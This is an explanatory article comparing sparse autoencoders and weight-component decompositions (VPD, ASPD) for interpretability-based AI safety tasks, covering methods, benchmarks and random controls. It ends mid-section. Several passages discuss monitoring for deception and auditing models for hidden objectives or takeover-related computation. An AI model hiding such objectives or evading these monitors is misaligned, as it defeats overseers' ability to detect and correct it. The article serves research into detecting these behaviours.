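# Choosing between activation dictionaries and weight components for AI safety tasks

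## What activation dictionaries and weight components are

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Networks are hard to read because they consist of millions to trillions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers therefore try to split a network into smaller parts that a person can study more or less separately, mostly in one of two ways. An activation dictionary splits up the signals that pass through the network while it runs; the best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights, the stored numbers that process those signals, into weight components.

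AI safety researchers want to use such parts to detect when a model is dealing with a dangerous subject, steer its behaviour, delete knowledge it should not have, correct one behaviour without disturbing others, see what a round of fine-tuning changed, and search for hidden objectives. A common proposal is to use dictionaries for monitoring, probing and steering, and weight components for unlearning, editing, model comparison and auditing. Alternatives to both need less compute and no decomposition. The main ones are the linear probe, a simple classifier that works on activations, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small low-rank matrices to the weights.

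### Activations, weights and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token at each layer. Each of these vectors is called an activation. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small four-layer model whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Each layer of that model has six weight matrices. Four belong to attention, which moves information between tokens, and two belong to the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately and applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices.

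A weight matrix $W$ takes an activation $x$ and produces $y = Wx$. The activation changes with the text, while the matrix stays the same until somebody edits it. Most of the difference between the two kinds of decomposition follows from this.

Early attempts to split activations into single neurons, their individual coordinates, were disappointing because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once,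 because the overlaps then seldom cause confusion.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that explanation, arguing that the classic examples were misread. For instance, a neuron in an image model that fires for both fox faces and car fronts turns out to detect pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning, whereas a 2023 attempt made sense of only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on Cammarata's essay, quotes an estimate of roughly 90% for a newer model, but warns that the figures are not directly comparable. If Cammarata is right,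 a learned dictionary adds less to the plain neurons than most of the field assumed, though it still works the same way.

### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation out of a few learned ingredients. Researchers freeze the language model, collect a great many activations from one place in it, and train the autoencoder on them. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$:

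$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, computes a strength $f_i$ for each latent on each token. The function $\sigma$ (often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) leaves most strengths at zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's strength by its fixed direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results.

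Training has to balance two demands. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how linguistic representations emerge during pretraining, writes the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it without using fewer latents, by making every strength tiny and every direction correspondingly long. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If it is too low, single latents mix several concepts, and if it is too high, the reconstruction loses information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places the most interpretable dictionaries somewhere between these extremes and lists other choices that matter in practice, including the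 layer, the token positions and the ratio of $m$ to $n$. Because of these choices, two people can train quite different dictionaries on the same model.

The penalty also causes what *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) calls a shrinkage bias. Suppose an activation is $s$ times a single direction of length 1. The loss is then $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is minimized at $f = s - \lambda/2$, so the latent's strength $f$ is always less than the true strength $s$. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest strengths on each token. A variant, BatchTopK, instead fixes the average number kept per token across a batch. Another variant changes the reconstruction term to penalize changes in the language model's final predictions when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.

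Latents don't come with names, so a person or, now often, another language model has to look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and guess what they have in common. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a second check: intervene along the latent's decoder direction, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_i$ during a run, and watch what the model does. The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, which the AI company Anthropic put online for a day in May 2024. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) explains that the company added a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature vector to the model's internal representation of every word, and the chatbot then brought the bridge into every answer.

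Transcoders have the same two-part design but a different target. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, so its reconstruction term is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{x}\|^2$. Each latent connects a pattern in the layer's input to a pattern in its output, which lets an analyst follow a chain of latents from layer to layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent has several decoder directions and contributes to the outputs of several layers.

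A crosscoder is one dictionary for several sets of activations, taken from different layers or from two models that process the same text. It computes one shared list of latent strengths, $f = \sigma\big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}x^l + b\big)$, but has a separate decoder for each source $l$. The loss sums the reconstruction errors over all sources and adds a sparsity term that weights each latent's strength by the summed lengths of its decoder directions. When the two sources are a model before and after fine-tuning, a latent with a long decoder direction for the new model and a near-zero one for the old may represent something that fine-tuning added, although crosscoder training can also produce such latents as artefacts.

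Linear probes are much simpler, and they are the baseline that dictionaries have to beat. A researcher collects labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the model's activations $x$ on each. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ by minimizing cross-entropy loss, so that $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + b)})$ is close to 1 for one class and 0 for the other. An even cruder method averages activations instead of fitting a probe. Astral Codex Ten describes averaging a three-neuron model's activations over many contexts that involve cats; if the result is (0.8, 0, 0.35), that vector is the cat direction. Unlike a probe, which uses labels to find one chosen direction, a dictionary finds thousands of directions without labels, and the researcher then has to interpret them.

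### Splitting a weight matrix

A latent describes something the model has computed but doesn't identify the weights that computed it. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its work on parameter decomposition criticizes sparse autoencoders for this limitation, saying that they decode the inputs and outputs of the model's computations but not the computations themselves.

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but removing the weights that store it should not change the output on a text about something else. If so, one can look for parts of the weights that are each unnecessary on most inputs.

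In the current form of the method every weight matrix becomes a sum:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is one weight component, a matrix of rank 1. Multiplying it by an activation $x$ gives $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$. The component measures how much of the direction $v_c$ the activation contains and adds that amount of the direction $u_c$ to the output. Researchers say that it "reads" $v_c$ and "writes" $u_c$. The residual component $\Delta$ is $W$ minus the sum of the learned components. A matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns, so the components can include operations on concepts in superposition.

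A two-dimensional case is small enough to do by hand. Let

$$v_1 = (1,0),\quad u_1 = (0,2), \qquad v_2 = (0,1),\quad u_2 = (3,0)$$

Component 1 reads the first coordinate and writes twice that amount to the second. Component 2 reads the second coordinate and writes three times that amount to the first. Their sum is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and nothing is left over, so $\Delta = 0$. Now feed in $(1,0)$. Component 1 produces $(0,2)$ and component 2, which finds nothing to read, produces $(0,0)$. The output is $(0,2)$ whether component 2 is present, absent or at half strength; on this input the model does not need it. Feed in $(1,1)$ and the output is $(3,2)$. Delete component 1 and the same input gives $(3,0)$, so here the model does need component 1.

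The same matrix has other decompositions. The components $u = (3,2)$, $v = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $u = (-3,2)$, $v = (\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ also add up to $W$. With this pair, the input $(1,0)$ needs both components: one produces $(1.5,1)$ and the other $(-1.5,1)$, which add up to $(0,2)$. If a model mostly receives inputs like $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the original pair gives the shorter explanation, because each input needs only one component. The second pair is shorter for a model that mostly receives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, for the same reason. Deciding which decomposition is right therefore takes data as well as the weights, so a decomposition is always relative to the texts it was trained on.

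### How the training finds the components

A real model has far too many components and inputs to test each deletion separately, so researchers train a second network, the causal importance function, alongside the components. It predicts a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. A value of 0 means researchers could delete the component there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and a value of 1 means they could not. The residual component always gets 0 because the decomposition is supposed to work without it. In VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the importance function is an eight-layer transformer, deeper and wider than the language model under study. Its input is that model's activations from every decomposed matrix across the whole text.

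A component's causal importance differs from the size of what it writes, $\|u_c\|\,(v_c\cdot x)$. A component can write a large amount and still have low causal importance if later layers cancel or ignore it. The VPD paper uses both measures, and it matters which one a result is based on.

The predictions then have to survive a test. For each component the training procedure draws a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

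and runs the model with $m_c u_c v_c^{\top}$ in place of $u_c v_c^{\top}$. The mask always lies between the importance value and 1. With $g = 1$ the component stays fully on; with $g = 0$ it can end up anywhere from absent to intact. The masked model should make the same predictions as the original for every possible choice of the numbers $r_c$, and the training loss measures how far the two sets of predictions diverge. On the input $(1,0)$ in the example above, the correct importances are 1 and 0, and the output stays at $(0,2)$ whatever mask component 2 receives. Had the importance function also put component 2 at 0 on the input $(1,1)$, some masks would have turned $(3,2)$ into $(0,2)$, and the resulting error would have pushed the prediction up.

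Partial masks switch components marked as unimportant back on at random, because a decomposition could otherwise pass the test without revealing how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate component for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as important only there. One more component, marked as important nowhere, makes the components sum to the model's weights. This lookup table would pass if the test only deleted everything marked as unimportant. Under partial masks, hundreds of irrelevant components are partly active in every run and spoil the output. The same requirement discourages feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to break one broad latent into many narrow ones. It also catches pairs of components that cancel each other out. Deleting both together changes nothing, but deleting either alone changes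 the output, so both count as important.

VPD has four aims, and most of its training loss follows from them. One is that the components should add up to the original weights. The residual $\Delta$ is defined as whatever difference remains, and a penalty on its squared entries keeps it small, so that it contains little of the model. The decomposition should also be minimal, meaning that as few components as possible matter on any one input. A penalty on $|g|^p$, summed over components and tokens, pushes the importances $g$ towards zero.

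The third aim, mechanistic faithfulness, is the mask requirement that any set of components that includes the important ones should reproduce the model's output. There are infinitely many possible masks, so VPD tests some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for those that change the output most. The search has to use the same mask numbers for every text in a batch. This steers it towards systematic faults in the decomposition and away from accidental noise on a single text, which an unrestricted search could nearly always exploit.

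Simplicity is the hardest of the four to define. Restricting a component to rank 1 keeps it simple, but two unrelated operations that share a direction can add up to a rank-1 matrix, and the penalty on importance doesn't favor separating them. VPD therefore penalizes components more heavily if they matter often. Ignoring constant factors, a component that is fully important on $k$ tokens of a batch adds $k\log_2(1+k)$ to the penalty. One component that matters on four tokens adds $4\log_2 5 \approx 9.3$, while two components that matter on two tokens each add a total of $2 \times 2\log_2 3 \approx 6.3$, so splitting the component lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of computational simplicity and chose this penalty largely because it worked.

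Some operations need more than rank 1. Rotating a signal within a plane, for example, takes two rank-1 pieces that are always important together. VPD includes a clustering step that groups such pieces across matrices. The VPD paper calls the groups "components" and the rank-1 pieces "parameter subcomponents". It seldom uses the groups in its analyses, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

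### From toy models to language models

The method is new, and its versions differ in ways that affect what one can conclude from them. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Each of its components was a complete set of weights, as large as the whole network. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input, kept the top $k$, and trained those to reproduce the output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* listed three obstacles to using APD on larger models: its memory use, its narrow range of workable settings (above all for $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model), and its unreliable gradient estimates. Their method, SPD, introduced the rank-1 pieces, the learned importance function and the random masks.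 They also ran SPD only on toy models. Each component had its own tiny importance network, whose only input was the number $v_c \cdot x$.

An importance network that cannot look at the surrounding tokens is too limited for text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example of a sentence that contains the word "bank" twice, where the second occurrence matters more for the prediction. Such a network has to score both alike. They gave the importance function an attention step, recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer that copies tokens, and decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes and their sports. VPD followed in April 2026 with the adversarial masks, the frequency penalty and a single importance network for the whole model. It was the first version to decompose a complete language model, a small one with 67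 million parameters. The model's 24 matrices yielded about 10,000 components that were actually used, about 205 of them important at a typical token. VPD added the adversarial masks because, without them, a search could find masks on supposedly unimportant components that made the model's predictions worse than random. VPD has reduced this weakness but not removed it.

### A signal and an operation

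The two-component matrix also shows how the two kinds of decomposition differ in use. Suppose another matrix in the model adds $(0,5)$ to the same activation that receives the output of $W$. On the input $(1,1)$, the activation is then $(3,2) + (0,5) = (3,7)$. An ideal dictionary for this activation has one latent that writes $(1,0)$, with strength 3, and one that writes $(0,1)$, with strength 7. Setting the second latent to zero during the run leaves $(3,0)$. Deleting component 1 from $W$ leaves $(3,5)$, because the other matrix still adds $(0,5)$.

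The dictionary therefore lets a researcher work on a signal, whatever its source. Changing the signal affects only that run. The stored model doesn't change, so the activation is $(3,7)$ again on the next run unless the same intervention is still in place. A weight component lets a researcher work on one operation. Deleting it produces a different model, which processes every later input with the altered matrix, though some outputs may stay the same. Without component 1, $W$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$ instead of $(0,2)$, but it still sends $(0,1)$ to $(3,0)$ because component 1 uses only the first coordinate, which is zero in that input.

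This is why activation dictionaries are usually matched with monitoring and steering, which deal with a particular run, and weight components with unlearning and editing, which have to last. Unlearning and editing must hold even when someone downloads the weights and runs them without added safeguards. The case for weight components also assumes that deleting one leaves the output unchanged wherever its causal importance is zero. So far this argument rests only on definitions, and it describes what an ideal decomposition would allow. Deleting a component turns $W$ into $W - u_1v_1^{\top}$, which is a rank-1 change to a matrix, the same kind of change that LoRA learns directly from examples.

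In practice, the two methods overlap. The quantity $v_c \cdot x$ is a linear readout of an activation, so a weight component can also serve as a monitor, and researchers have used SAE directions to guide weight edits. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats the transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, since each of its latents also reads one direction and writes another. VPD's designers distinguish the two because, in their view, a transcoder replaces part of the model with wider layers of a different form and can learn computations that the original could not carry out, while weight components are only another way of writing down the existing weights.

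Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), proposed by Cao and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It trains a sparse dictionary on activations together with a set of rank-1 weight components, one for each latent. A component is on at a token exactly when its latent is active there. The components have to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. This test is much more local than VPD's comparison of the model's final predictions, and it takes less compute in a deep network. Cao and colleagues have applied ASPD to one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times the size of VPD's. They tried adding VPD's further requirements on the weights and on ablation, but left them out after finding mixed or harmful effects. As a result, ASPD's loss has no term that makes the components add up to $W$. Deleting a component subtracts $u_cv_c^{\top}$ from the matrix,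 but training does not guarantee that the matrix contained it in the first place.

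## Defining the task and the baselines before choosing a method

Editing and unlearning change a model's weights, so a description of the model in terms of its weights should make both easier. Braun and colleagues made this argument when they introduced parameter decomposition, and it is still the main reason given for using weight components on these tasks. Lee Sharkey of Goodfire repeats it in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he says that someone who knows which vector in the weights performs a function can modify that vector. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a dictionary has a different mathematical form from the model it describes, which makes it hard to plan a precise edit or to predict how the model will behave on text unlike the text studied.

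None of this shows that editing weight components works better than ordinary fine-tuning, which Sharkey calls a separate question. Sharkey, who helped invent parameter decomposition, also expects weight components to be at least as useful as dictionaries for monitoring. A model's activations might point in a different direction in each situation where it deceives people, so an SAE would yield many narrow latents and no general one. If the same weights produced the deception each time, a monitor could watch for their use, but such a deception component is so far hypothetical.

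### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) give a more general reason to distrust dictionaries in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the activations compactly, from features of the model, which its later computations use. Training a dictionary on one layer in isolation targets features of the activations, which can differ from features of the model.

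Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can learn one latent for each kind of object, with one active at a time, or one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the first solution. The researcher then gets a "red square" latent but no "red" latent, and can't detect the mistake from that layer's activations.

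Another of their examples is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next matrix reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products of the approximation. Decomposing the ten activations will probably not find the direction that matters. In a real layer, many such circuits overlap, and the by-products may look meaningful because they are active on related inputs. Activations can also carry facts about the data that the model never uses. A latent that tracks such a fact may pass every test of how well it detects that fact and still have no effect on what the model does next.

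Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that this argument isn't conclusive, and commenters on their post raise good objections. One would be content to know that the model represents red squares, even if it handles "red" and "square" separately. Another points out that researchers can intervene on a latent and see whether the output changes as expected. One of the two replies that the same defences would work for plain neurons, which represent the activations exactly, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find out what later layers use. Another comment says that studying the weights isn't enough, because knowing everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B does not reveal whether it is safe until somebody finds out what A and B are.

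The objection to dictionaries matters most when the aim is to change a model or explain its behaviour. It matters less for a detector, which only has to be right about the inputs it will receive. Chughtai and Bushnaq think the standard versions of transcoders and crosscoders inherit the problem, so switching to them wouldn't remove it.

### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Dictionaries have done badly on some of the tasks that the proposal assigns to them. In two large evaluations, simpler methods detected known concepts better than SAEs did, and in one of them they were also better at steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these results leave out what dictionaries are good at, which is discovering unknown concepts. Detection, steering and unlearning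 start with a concept the researcher has already named, and few simple methods can produce a list of candidates when the concept is unknown.

They also explain that a probe on an SAE's latents does worse than the baseline because the SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a token than the original activation. Prompting steers well, they add, because developers have trained chatbots to follow instructions.

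Their main example of discovery is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts), selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses had stronger statistical support than those from prompting a language model, topic modelling or selecting features directly from the embeddings. Latents don't need to be very reliable for this purpose, because once a latent has suggested a hypothesis, a researcher can label the headlines directly and discard the latent. A latent that misses half of all cases would make a poor monitor, but it may still suggest a true hypothesis.

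This evidence is encouraging, but using an SAE to describe headlines is some way from a safety audit, and Movva co-wrote both the headline study and the position paper. A study closer to an audit used SAEs to find which features of chatbot responses predict human ratings, and found that toxic responses had high win rates. Peng and colleagues qualify their distinction by noting increasingly good results for SAEs on known concepts, and they accept that someone who thinks the important problems all involve known concepts could reject their conclusion. Their argument also leaves open whether weight components, which are also learned without labels, could be used for discovery.

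### Questions to ask about the task

It is easier to choose a method by the task's properties than by the task's name. The first property to consider is whether the concept is known. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot say beforehand which concept answers the question, however familiar it turns out to be. For example, a researcher might know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. Asking whether a text concerns pathogens involves a known concept, while asking what a fine-tuning run taught the model involves an unknown one.

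The next step is to decide whether the aim is to read something or to change it, because the two can require different directions. Suppose an activation is $x = a_1(1,0) + a_2(1,1)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strengths of two concepts. The dot product of $x$ with $(1,-1)$ is $a_1$, so $(1,-1)$ is a perfect probe for the first concept. But it is a poor steering vector, because adding it to $x$ raises $a_1$ by 2 and lowers $a_2$ by 1. Raising $a_1$ alone requires adding $(1,0)$.

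If the aim is to change the model's behavior, the choice of method depends partly on who will run it. A steering vector or a system prompt may be enough if a company serves the model from its own computers, but not if outsiders have the weights.

The available labels determine which baselines can be used. With examples of text that does and does not contain a concept, one can train a linear probe or compute a difference-of-means vector, which is the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second. With examples of the desired behaviour, one can fine-tune with LoRA. Without labels, the simplest baseline is usually a prompt.

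Finally, results in safety work nearly always have to hold on inputs unlike those used to develop them. This affects the test more than the choice of method. Holding back whole topics, languages or styles of attack tests this better than holding back a random tenth of the examples. The requirement is also a reason not to decompose a model on only a handful of prompts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes Christensen's 2025 experiments on isolated prompts because those prompts don't determine what the components should do on other text, even though the components reproduce the model's output on the prompts themselves.

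VPD's mask requirement is meant to help explanations of single texts add up to an account of the whole model. If it holds, the components that explain one text can be merged with those that explain another, and the combined set should work for both. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

The answers lead to a short list of candidate methods and baselines to compare them against. The last column gives a control for chance, which every comparison needs in addition to a strong baseline.

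| Concept | Aim | Labels | Candidate decomposition | Strongest simple baseline | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Read | Yes | SAE latents, or the readout of a weight component | Linear probe on raw activations | Latents of a random dictionary |
| Known | Read | No | SAE latent chosen by its description | Prompting a language model to judge the text | Randomly chosen latents |
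| Known | Change particular runs | Optional | SAE latent direction | Prompting; difference-of-means steering if there are labels | Random directions of equal length |
| Known | Change the weights | Yes | Weight components to delete or rewrite | LoRA on the same examples | Equally many random components |
| Unknown: what fine-tuning changed | Read | No | Crosscoder, or a decomposition of the weight difference | Raw weight difference | Difference between two runs on unrelated data |
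| Unknown: what drives a behaviour | Read | Only for the behaviour | Dictionary latents | Individual neurons; prompting a language model for hypotheses | Latents of a random dictionary |

The raw weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the original's. For both kinds of unknown concept, ordinary behavioural testing is another baseline. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

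### What makes a comparison unfair

Training an SAE needs no labels, but picking the latent that best separates honest from dishonest answers does. A linear probe used as a baseline should then be trained on the same labeled examples. If the researcher instead picks a latent by reading its description, the fair baseline is a prompt that contains the same description.

Compute is harder to equalize. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training one SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. A linear probe needs only the activations on its labelled examples. But one dictionary can serve hundreds of tasks, and published dictionaries already exist for some models. A fair report gives both the total compute and the extra compute for each new task.

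Hand-picked examples are most misleading when there are many to pick from. Suppose a dictionary has 73,728 latents, all unrelated to the concept, and each classifies 100 balanced examples by an independent coin flip. The average latent will get 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best will get about 71 right. On held-out examples, that best latent will fall back to about 50, so testing on them reveals this kind of luck. But a random direction in a real model's activations may overlap slightly with the concept, and among tens of thousands of directions some will overlap a good deal. Held-out data don't remove the effect of this overlap on the score, so a random control is needed to measure it.

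Weight edits also need a baseline. Cao and colleagues divided each edit's precision by the precision of an edit that removed the same number of randomly chosen components. For edits aimed at a single feature of Qwen-3-8B, VPD's components scored 0.9, no better than a random choice, and nobody would have noticed this problem without the random edits. The score isn't conclusive evidence of how good VPD can be, because Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and decomposed a single matrix, whereas VPD's designers had decomposed a whole model.

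### Random dictionaries that score almost as well

Korznikov and colleagues turned this control into a systematic check. They began with artificial data, where each data point was a vector of 100 numbers made by adding an average of 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct number of active latents.

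When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which would usually count as a fairly good reconstruction, but one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the directions. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This could be a problem for safety researchers, who may well be looking for something rare.

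For real activations nobody has the list of true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with crippled ones. One variant had random decoder directions that training could not change, and another had a random, fixed encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" variant, training could move each decoder direction only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. On Gemma-2-2B the crippled SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on standard tests:

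- Interpretability, measured by how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active, was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.
- Accuracy at detecting a concept from a single latent was 0.69 against 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50.
- Causal editing was 0.73 against 0.72. This test swaps latents between, say, Paris and Tokyo, and checks that the model moves Paris to Japan but still has its inhabitants speak French.

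These figures need careful reading because the soft-frozen variant is far from random. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The variants with completely fixed parts did worse on some measures, as one would hope. They explained 58–60% of the variance, compared with 79% for a soft-frozen SAE and 85% for an ordinary one, and the fixed decoder scored 0.57–0.62 on causal editing. Training does teach SAEs something, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence of it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

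*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had already raised a similar doubt by changing the language model instead of the dictionary. If latents from a random network get good interpretability scores, a readable description cannot show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most comparisons between SAEs use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of these tests in three ways. First, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation of these scores is $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Second, Chanin tracked scores over the course of SAE training,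 when they should rise. Third, Chanin compared scores with true quality on artificial data where the right directions are known.

| Test | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference | Outcome of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | Detection of concepts, on 113 datasets | 0.004 | Most reliable of the six |
| Sparse probing, one latent | The same, on 5 datasets | 0.035 | Follows true quality, but a noisy guide to small differences |
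| Automated interpretation | Whether a description predicts a latent's activity | 0.016 | Little power to separate similar SAEs |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | Changing one fact while keeping others | 0.004 | Some power to separate similar SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether deleting latents damages one probe and spares related ones | 0.083, for an average score of 0.094 | Unusable |
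| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether deleting latents removes a bias from a probe | 0.031 | Unusable |

When 500 latents were deleted, the two tests that failed gave lower scores as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Both tests delete latents to change one thing and spare another, which is close to what someone editing or steering a model wants to do.

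The other tests can detect large differences but are unreliable for small ones. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured just reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The average correlation between different tests' rankings of the variants was only 0.08.

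A published benchmark score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two similar dictionaries, and it takes several training runs to show that one design is better. The audit covers only dictionaries, and it left out SAEBench's unlearning test, which needs a chat model. Its training and artificial-data checks rely on one language model and one family of artificial models. Somebody who wants to use a dictionary for a safety task will learn more from testing it directly on that task, against a simple baseline and a random dictionary.

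### Individual neurons as a baseline

Neurons are a convenient baseline for both families of methods. They require no extra training and have no reconstruction error. An MLP's output matrix is a sum $\sum_i w_i e_i^{\top}$, where $e_i$ picks out neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the direction that neuron writes to. Each term is a rank-1 piece of the weights, so one can monitor a neuron like a latent or delete its term like a weight component. Any learned decomposition of an MLP should outperform this baseline.

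Until recently, neurons seemed an easy baseline to beat. Peng and colleagues, for instance, say the selling point of SAEs is that people can explain latents much more accurately than neurons. Cammarata's October 2026 estimates put that in doubt. *I Can See Everything* quotes a preliminary estimate that, in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

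According to Cammarata, some neurons seem to mix meanings because they generalize from one meaning to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would find two unrelated meanings. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which is consistent with this explanation.

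The sampling error on the earlier figure of 70% of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL is about 4 percentage points either way, which matters less than what counts as one main meaning and how much a good description is worth. Random dictionaries also did well when tested on whether descriptions fit, so neurons need the same controls as latents. Neuron descriptions can also fail in the way Chughtai and Bushnaq point out. If ten neurons compute $x^2$ together, ten accurate descriptions may not combine into a description of $x^2$.

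According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda's reservation is that understanding some of what each neuron does would not rule out neurons doing something harmful in combination. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. This may not matter for monitoring a known concept, because one can measure how accurately the neuron detects it. But an auditor who wants to establish that a model has no hidden objective would need a complete picture, which Nanda thinks is hard to guarantee.

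## Checking that a decomposition is sound and affordable on your model

Benchmarks and random controls test whether a latent or a component is good at a task. Someone who plans to change a model also needs to know whether the parts of a decomposition behave like parts of that model, and whether they have enough compute to run the method on a model of that size. Two papers from 2026 compare weight components with transcoders directly. The VPD paper uses its four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and the ASPD paper uses three pretrained models, the largest with 8 billion.

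### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their small model, then replaced all four MLP layers at once with sparse versions and measured how far the model's cross-entropy loss rose from the intact model's 2.71. This loss is the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

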